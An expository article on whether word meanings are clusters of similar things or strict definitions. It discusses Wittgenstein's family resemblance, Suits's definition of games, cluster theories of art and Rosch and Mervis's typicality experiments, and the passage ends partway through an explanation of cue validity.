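# Word meanings as clusters of similar things rather than strict definitions

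## What does it mean to say that a word names a cluster?

A speaker who knows the word "bird" can usually tell whether it applies to a creature she has never seen before. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such a speaker knows. The oldest answer is that she knows a definition, a rule that every bird satisfies and nothing else does. On a rival account, developed in the second half of the twentieth century, the word names a cluster, a group of things that are more similar to one another than to most things outside the group, whether or not they all share any one feature.

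### The classical view

An even number is a whole number that leaves no remainder when divided by two. All even numbers meet this condition and nothing else does, so anyone who can do the division can tell whether any given number is even. The older, classical view of word meaning holds that ordinary words work in the same way, even if their definitions are harder to state.

Philosophers put this in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for belonging to a category if nothing can belong without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it belongs. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, lists four conditions for the word "triangle": a triangle lies in a plane, is closed, has exactly three sides, and has straight sides. Each condition is necessary, but none is sufficient alone, since a hexagon also lies in a plane and is closed.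 Any figure that meets all four is a triangle.

The classical theory makes a claim about speakers as well as words. In *Classical Theory of Concepts*, Raatikainen distinguishes two assumptions that people often conflate: that virtually every concept has a definition in simpler terms, and that anyone who has the concept knows that definition. On the second assumption, anyone who understands "vixen" knows that a vixen is a female fox.

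Part of the classical theory's appeal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains, is that one list of conditions would account for how people learn a concept (they assemble it from its parts), how they sort things under it (they check each part) and what it applies to (whatever has all the parts). The theory also underpins a way of doing philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces it to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates asks what all pious things have in common and looks for counterexamples to each answer. Psychologists have almost universally given up the theory, but some philosophers, including Frank Jackson and Christopher Peacocke, have continued to defend a qualified version.

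Some birds lack several of the features by which people ordinarily recognise birds, such as flying, singing and being small. Penguins, for example, are birds but do not fly, so "feathered flying thing" fails as a definition of "bird". This does not prove that "bird" has no definition, since "animal with feathers" works much better, at least for animals alive today.

Swartz lists seventeen typical features of lemons, including being yellow, sour, juicy, ovoid and thick-skinned, and takes them away one at a time. A fruit that was like a lemon in every respect except for being pink would probably still count as a lemon, and so would a sweet one. Few if any of the features are necessary, and the whole list is more than sufficient, because a fruit could lack two or three of them and still qualify. He concludes that people know perfectly well what "lemon" means but cannot give a classical definition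 of it. However, the argument depends on his choice of features. The list omits the fruit's genes and ancestry, and a defender of definitions could say that these are what make it a lemon.

The *extension* of a word is the set of things it applies to. Swartz includes past and future things, so "passenger pigeon" has a large extension although the species is extinct, while "mermaid" presumably has an empty one. The *intension* is the description or rule we use to pick those things out. Adding to the description generally shrinks the set, as there are fewer round black things than black things. Someone defining a familiar word is trying to find a description that fits a set speakers already more or less agree on. Swartz tries this with "religion". The description "a specific system of belief" also covers communism and science, and narrowing it to monotheistic beliefs excludes Hinduism and Buddhism.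 If the classical view is right, some other description fits exactly, but Swartz thinks only a tiny number of words have such a description.

### Things as points in a space

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the things we call games have no feature common to all of them and are linked by overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances. Douglas Gasking, whom Swartz credits with the term "cluster concept", published his paper "Clusters" in an Australian journal in May 1960. According to the University of Melbourne's *Professor Douglas Gasking*, the same journal had earlier published an article on Wittgenstein as a teacher by Gasking and A. C. Jackson. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested the idea in experiments and found that people judge some members of a category to be better examples of it than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky,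 the founder of the online forum LessWrong, presented the idea to a general audience in a series of essays in early 2008; the LessWrong Wiki's *A Human's Guide to Words* lists 28 of them. Critics have called the series a reinvention of older philosophy. Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, grants that the philosophers were first but thinks that Yudkowsky reached a similar view through cognitive science.

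Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, begins with colour. A computer can store a colour as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue in it. In the essay's example, blue is 0:0:5, blue-green is 0:3:2 and red is 5:0:0. Blue looks closer to blue-green than to red, and we can use the numbers to calculate how much closer. The straight-line distance from blue to blue-green is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, and the distance from blue to red is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1.

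Thingspace extends this from colours to everything. It is an imagined space with at least one dimension for each characteristic an object can have, such as its mass, volume, shape, colour, and even each letter of its DNA. A particular robin is a single point in this space. If mass is measured in grams, a 70-gram robin sits at 70 on the mass dimension. If we plot many robins by mass and volume alone, the points fall roughly along a line, because bigger robins are heavier. They don't fall on it exactly, so a full description still needs both numbers.

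The line lets someone who knows a robin's volume estimate its mass without weighing it. Much of the usefulness of category words depends on similar correlations among many more features. In *Categorization*, Lupyan (2026) gives the example of a person who recognises an apple and can then infer how it will probably taste and that it will bruise if dropped.

Yudkowsky then maps all the world's birds as points. Robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons form tight groups in a dense centre, eagles and falcons lie a little way off, and penguins, chickens and ostriches lie further out. These points are the extension of "bird". He pictures the intension as a glow over the same region, bright at the centre, dim around the ostriches and absent at the distant point for Abraham Lincoln. The meaning of "mother" has the same structure. The brightest part covers women who conceive a child, give birth to it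 and raise it, while egg donors, surrogates and adoptive mothers each have only some of these features.

On Yudkowsky's account, birds were already clumped together in thingspace before people observed them and formed a category that roughly overlays the clump. The map alone does not quite support the claim that the clumps came first, because it needs a measure of distance and the features of a bird do not supply one. If we record mass in milligrams instead of grams, differences in mass grow a thousandfold and can outweigh every other difference. Yudkowsky chooses whichever measure best matches the similarities that people perceive. But then a clump may reflect the birds, the people looking at them, or both. Perceived similarity also depends on the subject. Lupyan reports that people judge grey to be closer to white when they think of hair, and closer to black when they think of clouds.

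### Three claims that are easy to confuse

To say that a word names a cluster can therefore mean at least three things.

- The world is clumped. Features go together, so that things form groups with thinly populated gaps between them.
- Minds represent categories by similarity. People sort a new thing by how closely it resembles the members they know, and do not run through a list of conditions.
- No definition fixes what the word applies to.

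Writers on the subject often move from one of these three claims to the next without saying so. Yudkowsky, for example, goes from clusters of things in the world to categories in the mind, and gives this as a reason why words have no strict definitions. But any one of the claims could be true while the other two were false.

The chemical elements form distinct clusters, since no atom lies halfway between lithium and a neighbouring element. Yet lithium also has a definition, the element whose atoms have three protons, and a chemist can apply it without comparing a sample to other lithium.

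The word "triangle" has an undisputed definition, and possible triangles vary continuously. People still treat some triangles as better examples than others, and this thinking by similarity can lead them into mistakes. In an experiment that Lupyan describes, participants rated a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one. They were also much more likely to think that it was not a "real" triangle and to insist, wrongly, that its angles did not add up to 180 degrees.

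Conceptual atomism, a theory that the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended, shows how words could lack definitions without their meanings depending on similarity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the theory holds that the concept behind a word like "bird" has no internal structure, neither a definition nor a set of typical features. The concept is about birds because of how it is connected to birds in the world, and the theory doesn't require things in the world to fall into clusters.

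Evidence for one claim about clusters may not support another, especially when the first is about minds and the second is about meanings. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, distinguishes the psychologist's question of how people sort things from the philosopher's question of what a concept refers to. Researchers once hoped that a single answer would do for both, as a definition would have done. They now know that people use typical features, remembered examples and bits of theory on different occasions, and Shea thinks none of this settles reference in any straightforward way. For example, even if experiments show that people recognise birds by their resemblance to robins, "bird" may still have a definition that most people never consult.

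Loose descriptions of extensions make it easy to miss the difference between what a word applies to and what people apply it to. Yudkowsky writes in *Extensions and Intensions* that the extension of his "tiger" concept is everything he calls a tiger. Taken literally, this means he could never be wrong when he calls something a tiger. But someone who sees a bat at dusk and calls it a bird is wrong. Swartz's wording allows for such mistakes because it limits the extension to what *properly* falls under the term. The claim about definitions is about extensions in Swartz's sense.

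### Definitions as pointers

In *Similarity Clusters*, Yudkowsky explains how dictionaries can be useful even if many words have no exact definition. He starts with an old story in which Plato's Academy is said to have defined a human being as a featherless biped. Diogenes the Cynic then produced a plucked chicken and announced that it was Plato's man, so the Platonists added "with broad nails" to their definition.

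Under the classical view, Diogenes's plucked chicken showed that the definition of a human being as a "featherless biped" needed repair. Yudkowsky looks at what a listener does with the definition. She hears "featherless biped", looks around, and finds a few dozen people and no plucked chickens. She notices that the people also talk, make tools and bleed red blood. Her idea of a human being is now much richer than the phrase, and when Diogenes arrives with his chicken, she can see at once that it does not belong with the others. The phrase only had to lead her to the right cluster, and Yudkowsky sees a dictionary as a book of such hints for matching words to clusters.

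Yudkowsky borrows an example from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that a logical chemistry book would explain "lithium" by telling the reader which minerals to look for and how to process them until she had a globule of pinkish silvery metal. Yudkowsky calls this kind of definition a treasure map. Such maps can mislead. A teacher who points at one tiger and says "tiger" may leave the learner thinking that the word means "yellow thing", and a teacher who only says "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" may make her think of giant hornets. Giving both the description and the examples works better. Yudkowsky makes an exception for mathematics, where the definition is the thing itself rather than a guide to finding it.

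Exceptions often don't matter when a definition is only meant to point to a cluster. If someone has explained birds as feathered flying things and been understood, Yudkowsky would call it nitpicking to object that penguins don't fly. His condition is that the definition works well enough in practice, which depends on what the speaker is using it for. The objection is fair against someone who argues that penguins must be able to fly because they are birds and birds are flying things. Such a definition is also least helpful at the edge of the cluster, because it can bring robins and sparrows to mind without telling the listener how far out the word still applies.

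Socrates would have objected more deeply to explaining a word by listing examples. Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher whom Reason interviewed, describes how Plato's early dialogues usually go. When Socrates asks what piety is, for example, someone mentions going to sacrifices and visiting the temple, and Socrates replies that he does not want a list. The list would help a foreigner learn the word, but Socrates could already recognise the acts that Athenians called pious. He wanted to know what made them all pious, and he assumed that something did.

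## Can words such as "game" be defined after all?

Wittgenstein's early philosophy shared Socrates's assumption and looked for a general form that every proposition has. He rejects the assumption in *Philosophical Investigations*, where he imagines a critic who complains that he has described many "language-games", such as a builder calling for stones and an assistant bringing them, but has never said what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and replies that the things we call language have no one thing in common that makes us use the same word for them all. He uses ordinary games to show how a word can work like that.

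### From chess to ring-a-ring-o'-roses

Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at actual games rather than assume they must have something in common because they share a name. Board games resemble card games in many ways, but each kind has features the other lacks. Ball games lack some of the features those two share. Chess has a winner and a loser, but patience has no second player, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. Ring-a-ring-o'-roses, where children dance in a circle and fall down, is still amusing but lacks most of the other features.

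Wittgenstein finds a network of similarities among games that overlap and criss-cross, as build, eye colour, gait and temperament do in a family. He compares extending a concept to spinning a thread. The thread is strong because many short fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs through its whole length.

This would be weak as a proof, because Wittgenstein considers only a handful of features, and one he didn't think of could still run through all his examples. The games researcher Jesper Juul notes in *Ring a Ring o' Roses as a Game* (2013) that they all involve people taking part in a socially defined activity. But so do weddings, and Wittgenstein was denying that games share a feature that *makes us use the same word*. He was also writing about the German word *Spiel*, which covers both play and games, as Eichberg points out in *Do we need a definition of games?*. The child with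 the ball is a clear case of *Spiel* but a less clear case of a game, so a definition of the English word might succeed where a definition of the German one would fail.

Wittgenstein also considers two ways of rescuing a definition. The first is to say that all games have a disjunction of properties in common, meaning that each game has at least one of them. He answers that this is only playing with words, like saying that what runs through the whole thread is the overlapping of its fibres. The second is to say that "game" covers the sum of several narrower concepts, as "number" covers cardinal, rational and real numbers, among others. Wittgenstein replies that we can give a word rigid limits, but we can also use it without them, and he thinks that is how we use "game". We can draw a boundary for a special purpose, but we didn't need one to use the word, just as people could measure a distance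 in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres.

The logician Gottlob Frege compared a concept to an area and said that an area with vague boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein responds by asking whether it is senseless to tell someone in a city square to "stand roughly there". We explain what a game is in a similar way, by describing some games and adding that these "and similar things" are games. He insists that the examples are not a poor substitute for a definition the teacher failed to find. In another of his cases, someone asks a helper to show the children a game, and the helper teaches them to gamble with dice. The person who asked can fairly say that he didn't mean that sort of game, even if dice never crossed his mind when he spoke.

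### Did Wittgenstein say that resemblance makes something a game?

Psychologists and linguists have often read Wittgenstein as offering a new account of category membership, in which something is a game if it sufficiently resembles other games. Ramscar and Hahn (1998), in *What Family Resemblances Are Not*, argue that he held no such view. Their example is the linguist George Lakoff, who attributes to Wittgenstein the claims that games resemble one another in various ways and that these resemblances are what makes games a category. Ramscar and Hahn accept the first attribution but reject the second. They think Wittgenstein dismissed the second idea as empty when he accused his opponent of playing with words.

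They also object to Lakoff's claim that the category has extensible boundaries, which expanded in the 1970s to include video games. They think the ordinary category has no boundary to extend, and that someone who draws one has made a new concept, related to the old one but importantly different.

Like Ramscar and Hahn, Lupyan denies that family resemblance defines the category, but he describes Wittgenstein's alternative differently. On his reading, when we use a category, we impose a definition on it that suits our goals. This goes further than Wittgenstein, who says that we can draw a boundary for a special purpose and that we manage without one the rest of the time. For example, the person who asked for a children's game had not imposed a definition that excluded dice.

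Ramscar and Hahn are right that Wittgenstein gives no rule for how much resemblance is enough, but in his account resemblance still helps to explain how a word spreads to new cases. He says that we call the various parts of language "language" *because of* the relationships among them, and that we perhaps call a new thing a number because of its relationship to things we already call numbers.

### Suits's definition

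The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games could be defined and that Wittgenstein had not looked hard enough. "His look was fleeting, and he saw very little," Suits wrote in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He had already set out his definition in an earlier essay.

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, gives conditions that he claims are necessary and sufficient for playing a game, and golf illustrates them. A golfer tries to bring about a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning golf, namely that the ball is in the hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. The golfer uses only the means that the rules permit, and the rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand. She accepts the rules just because they make it possible to play golf, which Suits calls the lusory attitude. His short version, which he admits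 is only approximate, is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In Suits's definition, whether someone is playing a game depends largely on their attitude to the rules. In a dialogue Suits invents, Smith wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert, and learns that a rule forbids him to take the quickest way, through B. He wants the rule revoked. Jones is making the same journey but wants to keep the rule, because he is trying to beat Robinson to C without going through B. Jones is playing a game and Smith is not, although someone watching them walk might see no difference. If Suits is right, Wittgenstein's advice to look at games was of limited use, because what games share lies partly in the players' reasons.

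Chess easily meets most of Suits's conditions. For example, its rules forbid a player from simply rearranging the pieces to trap the enemy king, though that would be easier. The goal is harder to fit because it is supposed to be independent of the game, and checkmate is a position in which the king cannot escape capture under the rules of chess. A defender of Suits could describe every such position as an arrangement of carved wood on a squared board, so chess may still meet this condition, but nobody who didn't know chess would think of aiming at those arrangements.

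Professional boxing is a test case for the lusory attitude. The prelusory goal is to have the opponent down for a count of ten, and Suits observes that shooting him through the head would be an extremely effective way to achieve it. Most boxers have reasons besides the rules for not shooting an opponent, so the rule against kicking is a better illustration. Suppose that a boxer dislikes boxing and fights only for the purse. An article in the New Statesman (2019) describes the lusory attitude as wanting to meet the challenge that the rules create, and on that reading the boxer may not be playing a game. Suits's own wording is less strict, because he treats the hope of a cash prize as a motive that a particular player may have for taking part, separate from the attitude that playing requires. On his account, a boxer who accepts the rules in order to box has the required attitude, even if he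 boxes only to be paid.

Suits excludes ring-a-ring-o'-roses. Eichberg quotes him as classing such activities among "pastimes and not games at all" and as calling them a kind of dance. Juul used to exclude it too, because its outcome doesn't vary, but changed his mind after playing it with his toddler. Children of two or three find it hard to coordinate the dancing and all fall down together, and the group sometimes fails. Noughts and crosses similarly stops working as a game once the players understand the strategy. The toddlers' version could fit Suits's conditions, since the goal is for everyone to be on the ground at once and there are easier ways to get there than singing and dancing first. It is less clear that a two-year-old accepts the singing and dancing *because* they make the activity possible.

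### The word or a replacement for it?

The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that Suits refuted Wittgenstein. In *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position on the definability of 'game'*, Johnson and Hudecki disagree, arguing that Suits's definition is both too narrow and too broad. They think it is too narrow because it excludes catch, which they say has no rules. Nobody can cheat at catch, and a parent whose child keeps holding on to the ball says "throw it back" without citing a rule. This seems to me the weaker half of their case, since a parent who walked over and took the ball from the child's hands each time would be moving the ball more efficiently but would no longer be playing catch.

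Their examples on the other side are harder to answer. Races, high-jumping and competitive swimming arguably meet all of Suits's conditions, yet English speakers don't ordinarily call a marathon a game. Boxing is similar, since people box but do not "play boxing". Suits himself says that games of pure chance only "almost conform" to his definition, although "game of chance" is an ordinary English phrase.

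Colin McGinn, one of Suits's defenders, replies that the definition is meant to capture the essence of games, not common usage. Johnson and Hudecki object that this assumes the point in dispute, because Wittgenstein doubted that every word has an essence behind its usage. Wittgenstein also anticipated a definition like Suits's. He wrote that if someone drew a sharp boundary around games, he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. The two concepts would be akin, like a blurred picture and a sharp one with similar patches of colour.

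Suits found something important that chess, golf, bridge and tennis share, and Wittgenstein does not hint at it in his brief survey. But Suits's definition does not match the ordinary use of "game", because it excludes a nursery game and includes the marathon. It is better understood as a replacement for the ordinary word, and a good one for someone who wants to know why people bother with unnecessary obstacles.

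### Any three of four

A more general objection to the claim that cluster words have no definitions doesn't require a feature that all games share. Suppose that only four features matter to whether something is a game: it has rules, it is a contest, it takes skill, and people do it for amusement. Suppose also that anything with at least three of the four is a game.

| Activity | Rules | Contest | Skill | Amusement | Total |
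|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Professional tennis | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| A card game of pure chance | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| A snowball fight | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Ring-a-ring-o'-roses | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| A lawsuit | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |

The first four activities have no feature in common, but any two of them share exactly two features, so they form a family of the kind Wittgenstein described. Yet having at least three of the four features is necessary and sufficient for being a game under this rule. In full, the rule requires rules, contest and skill; or rules, contest and amusement; or rules, skill and amusement; or contest, skill and amusement. This is a definition, though perhaps a bad one, because it also makes a lawsuit a game. Doctors use checklists of this form to diagnose some conditions.

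Wittgenstein's remark about playing with words is only a partial answer. He is right that the long disjunction doesn't explain why the four activities belong together, which Socrates would have wanted to know. But the classical view, as philosophers usually state it, requires only conditions that all members and only members meet, and a cluster with a fixed threshold provides them.

Giving the features unequal weights changes the definition but leaves it just as exact. Suppose rules count for three points, contest and skill for two each, and amusement for one, and an activity needs five points to count as a game. Then an activity is a game if it has rules and is a contest, if it has rules and takes skill, or if it is a skilful contest that people enter for amusement. Four features allow only sixteen combinations, and any fixed scheme of weights classifies each one as a game or not a game.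 Weights support the claim that "game" has no definition only if they change from one occasion to another without following any rule.

The word is harder to define if there is no fixed threshold for how many features a thing must have. Speakers might agree that three features are enough and one is too few, but have no settled practice about two. No list of combinations would then match their use of the word, because their use would not settle whether some combinations belong on the list. A defender of definitions could still offer a vague one, such as "has most of these features", which would give up the sharp line but keep the idea that a formula sums up what speakers know.

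If the list of features is open to additions, there is also no fixed formula for what counts as a game. When video games appeared, people had to decide whether playing against a machine was enough like playing against a person, and earlier lists might not have mentioned machines. A critic can write down the features that count today and revise the list tomorrow, but each version would only record how people had used the word so far. The claim that "game" has no definition still holds if existing usage leaves such decisions open. The logic of clusters cannot settle whether it does. That depends on speakers, and psychologists have studied the question partly by asking people to list the features of everyday things.

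### Everything resembles everything

In *Against Family Resemblance*, McGinn argues that resemblance is far too easy to come by, since everything is similar to any given thing in some respect. The category of things that look like someone who looks like Winston Churchill is useless, and it includes some dogs and clouds as well as people. Chains of resemblance are a particular problem. One car may share its colour with a second, and the second its model with a third, while the first and third share neither. If each link were enough for membership, any category could grow to include almost anything.

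His example is hitting stones with a stick to clear a patch of land, which looks much like golf but is not a game. This is a fair objection to the view that similarity in *some* respect is enough, but the toy rule easily excludes clearing land, which takes some skill but has none of the other three features. The lawsuit is harder to exclude because it shares as many features with chess as patience does. To exclude it, we need something like Suits's point about attitudes. The parties follow the court's rules to get a verdict, and not just to make litigation possible.

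Together, the two objections create a dilemma for the cluster theorist. Her theory lets in everything unless she says which similarities count, but if she says exactly which ones count and how much, she has written a definition. Psychologists face a version of the same problem. Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, reports that a number of theorists doubt whether similarity is defined and constrained well enough to explain how people categorise. Wittgenstein's answer was that training leads a learner to take the examples "in a particular way", which limits the similarities that matter to her without anyone having listed them. This is a plausible description of how children learn the word "game", but it doesn't explain why most of them end up agreeing about whether golf and stone-clearing are games.

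McGinn suggests that even if Suits's definition fails, all games may still have in common that they are games, just as straight, curved and squiggly lines are all lines. A concept can be indefinable without depending on resemblances between the things it covers. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help someone decide whether ring-a-ring-o'-roses is a game.

### Is "art" a cluster concept?

Wittgenstein expected definitions to work even less well in aesthetics and ethics. He compared looking for them to drawing sharp outlines around colours that merge completely, where a heart would be as correct as a rectangle. Morris Weitz developed the idea in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* (1956), arguing that "art" is an open concept. When a work resembles earlier novels in some ways but not others, critics have to decide whether to extend the word "novel" to it. Artists keep producing such works,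 and Weitz thought a definition of art would rule out the innovation that art depends on.

That does not follow, because Suits's definition of game-playing lets people invent new games, and a definition of art might be equally permissive. Maurice Mandelbaum raised a different difficulty in *Family Resemblances and Generalization Concerning the Arts* (1965). Two strangers who look alike do not have a family resemblance, because that also requires common ancestry. Wittgenstein's metaphor therefore depends on a connection that we cannot see by comparing faces. Works of art might be connected in a similar way by their makers' purposes or their relation to an audience, much as Suits found that games are connected by the players' reasons.

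Berys Gaut accepted that resemblance alone is too easy to find to determine what counts as art. In *"Art" as a Cluster Concept* (2000) he named ten features that count towards being art, including beauty or elegance, emotional expressiveness, intellectual challenge, originality, skill in the making, membership of an established art form, and an intention to make art. On his account, anything with all ten is art, and so are some things with fewer. A work must have at least one of the features, but no particular one is necessary.

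Because Gaut named the features, his theory is open to the other objection. Stephen Davies, in *The Cluster Theory of Art* (2004), questioned whether the theory is an alternative to defining art, since a definition can be a disjunction. Ten features allow 1,024 combinations, and if usage settled whether each one counts as art, someone could define art by listing the combinations that do. Gaut can reply that he was denying that art can be defined by individually necessary conditions. That claim is more modest than Weitz's, and it is compatible with art having a long and untidy definition.

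Critics have also called the list circular, because people need some idea of what art is before they can tell whether something belongs to an established art form or was intended as art. This is a serious fault if the list is supposed to explain art to someone who lacks the concept. It matters less if the list describes how people who already know plenty of paintings and novels decide whether something new is art.

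## Do the members of an everyday category share any features?

Wittgenstein chose which features of games to compare, and Gaut drew up his own list for art, so either could have overlooked something. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) instead asked hundreds of students to list the features. They wanted to know whether the members of ordinary categories share features, and whether the pattern of sharing could explain why people find some members better examples than others.

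### What 400 students wrote down

Rosch and Mervis used six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. For each they chose 20 items, ranging from obvious examples to doubtful ones. The furniture list began with chair and sofa and ended with vase and telephone. The order came from typicality ratings in an earlier study by Rosch, in which people rated on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category. The instructions for a similar task explained that a retriever is "a very doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, and that this has nothing to do with which dog a person would rather own.

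Each of 400 students then received six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. The instructions used a bicycle as an example. Its attributes might include having two wheels, having pedals and not using fuel, but students were told not to write "father" just because bicycles reminded them of their father. The pages named the items but not their categories, so students were not asked to describe a telephone as a piece of furniture. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false of an item. When students had listed an attribute for other items in a category but missed one it was plainly true of, the judges credited that item with it too. They could not add attributes of their own.

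Four of the six categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes were also true of many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit on the list, but also of bread. So at most one category had a shared attribute that could have served as a definition. The great majority of attributes belonged to only some members of a category, as Wittgenstein's account of games predicts.

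The choice of items made it hard for any attribute to be universal. A single item that doesn't belong can rule out a feature that all the real members share, and the lists include doubtful items, such as elevators as vehicles, and words and feet as weapons. Rosch and Mervis do not report a recount without these items. A recount would probably not have changed much. They found that the number of attributes fell as the number of items sharing them rose, so there can't have been many attributes that only two or three doubtful items kept from being universal.

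### Turning family resemblance into a number

Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. The following invented example uses four vehicles with three attributes each.

| Attribute | Car | Truck | Bicycle | Sled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
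| Engine | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Windscreen | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Open to the weather | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Pedals | no | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Runners | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Pulled by a rope | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| **Score** | **7** | **7** | **6** | **4** | |

No attribute belongs to all four vehicles. The car still scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, because it shares each of its attributes with at least one other vehicle. The sled shares only one of its three, so it scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

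When Rosch and Mervis ranked the real items by this score, the order closely matched the order of typicality. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The items in a category tended to have about the same number of attributes, so the match did not arise simply because people had written more about the typical items. The correlations hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis used a logarithmic version of the score, in which the step from one item to two counts for much more than the step from 18 to 19.

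The scores depend on students breaking objects down into short phrases, which may not be how people normally see a chair. Rosch and Mervis therefore used a second set of data, in which 15 people per category judged the overall similarity of every pair of items without listing features. A computer program then placed similar items close together in a space. In all five categories they tested, items with higher family-resemblance scores lay nearer the centre, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. This is a small, measured version of Yudkowsky's picture of "bird", although it maps people's judgements of the objects rather than the objects themselves.

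### An illusion of common elements

Students who heard the results, and audiences at talks, often refused to believe them. They felt sure that all furniture or all vehicles had many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this is an illusion that arises because people think of a category's best examples when they hear its name.

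To see whether the best examples could create the impression that a category's members share features, they counted the attributes common to the five most typical items in each category and to the five least typical. The most typical vehicles (cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles and trains) had 36 attributes in common, while the least typical (horses, blimps, skates, wheelbarrows and elevators) had two. For clothing the figures were 21 and none, and for fruit 16 and none. Someone who thinks of shirts and trousers but not purses and necklaces will therefore think that items of clothing seem to have many attributes in common.

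This could explain why Socrates was so confident that all pious acts share something. But Rosch and Mervis did not test what people were thinking of when they insisted on a common element, so the count shows only that the illusion would be easy to fall into. One way to test the explanation would be to compare categories. Even the five most typical vegetables had only three attributes in common, so if this explanation is right, people should be less convinced that vegetables share a common nature than that vehicles do. Some of the doubters may also have been right, and sensed a common feature that they could not put into words. For example, people listing the features of games could easily leave out the attitude that Suits found in players.

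### Resemblance to the neighbours

Tomato ranks near the bottom of Rosch and Mervis's list of 20 fruits and around the middle of their list of vegetables. They predicted that poor examples of a category would often resemble members of other categories as well as having little in common with their own. To test this, they asked another 400 students to write down three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more clearly students favored its own category over the others, with correlations from 0.67 for vegetables to 0.83 for furniture.

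Rosch and Mervis then tested narrower categories, using 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. One group of students rated how typical each picture was, and another listed its attributes. Pictures with higher family resemblance were again rated more typical, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. For chairs and cars, they also counted how many attributes each picture shared with the most similar categories, such as sofas and stools for chairs. More typical chairs and cars tended to share fewer attributes with those categories, with correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

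Later results for abstract categories are more mixed. In *The generalized polymorphous concept account of graded structure in abstract categories*, Verheyen, Stukken and colleagues compared a model that counts only features shared within a category with one that also counts features shared with other categories. The second model did better for three of the seven categories, and those three were the most abstract.

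### Categories made of letters

All these findings are correlations, and ordinary categories come with a long history. Perhaps chairs seem typical for some other reason, such as how often people talk about them, and their family resemblance merely goes along with it. Rosch and Mervis therefore made up categories out of strings of letters, so that they could control the resemblances themselves. One category had these six members:

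JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter appears in all six strings. The two middle strings share the most letters with the others and score 21 by the method used for vehicles, while the two end strings score 15. Students saw the letters of each string in a scrambled order, so the pattern was not obvious, and learned to tell these strings from a second category that used different letters. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the end strings. After practice, they recognised the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the end strings in 692, and they also judged the middle strings to be better examples. A control group learned categories in which every string had the same family-resemblance score, and the researchers found no reliable differences between those strings.

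This supports the view that resemblance had a causal effect, because the researchers decided which strings would resemble the others. However, Rosch and Mervis acknowledge that the letters shared by most strings were also the ones students saw most often, so familiarity may have contributed.

Their last experiment makes familiarity a less likely explanation. They paired the control strings, which all had equal scores, with a rival category that used some of the same letters. Students now saw the overlapping letters more often than the rest, yet they found the strings containing them harder. The students made 7.1 errors on strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most, and they judged the strings with the least overlap to be the best examples. Each group was small, and the strings were artificial, unlike the members of everyday categories. Still, the experiments show that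 people can learn a category with no common element, and that the pattern of resemblance is enough to make some members seem better than others.

### Chairs have more in common than furniture

The pictures of chairs had many more attributes in common than the items of furniture did. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) examined this difference by asking students to list attributes for words at three levels of generality, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". They kept an attribute if at least six of the 20 students who saw a word listed it, and seven judges then made any corrections they all agreed on. No attributes remained for "furniture". "Chair", "table" and "lamp" had an average of seven, and narrower terms such as "kitchen chair" had only slightly more, at 7.8. For vehicles, the figures were one attribute at the broadest level, 11.7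 for words like "car", and 16.8 for words like "sports car".

Rosch and colleagues call the level of "chair" and "car" the *basic level*, the broadest level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common. Other measures pointed to the same level. For example, people describe much the same movements for sitting down on any chair, but almost no movements that are common to using furniture in general. In her later summary, *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch adds that the outlines of two cars overlap far more than those of a car and a motorcycle, and that people can still recognise an outline averaged from several members of a basic category.

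Rosch and colleagues explain the basic level in terms of *cue validity*, which measures how well a feature predicts a category:

cue validity = (how often the feature occurs in the category) ÷ (how often it occurs in all the relevant categories)

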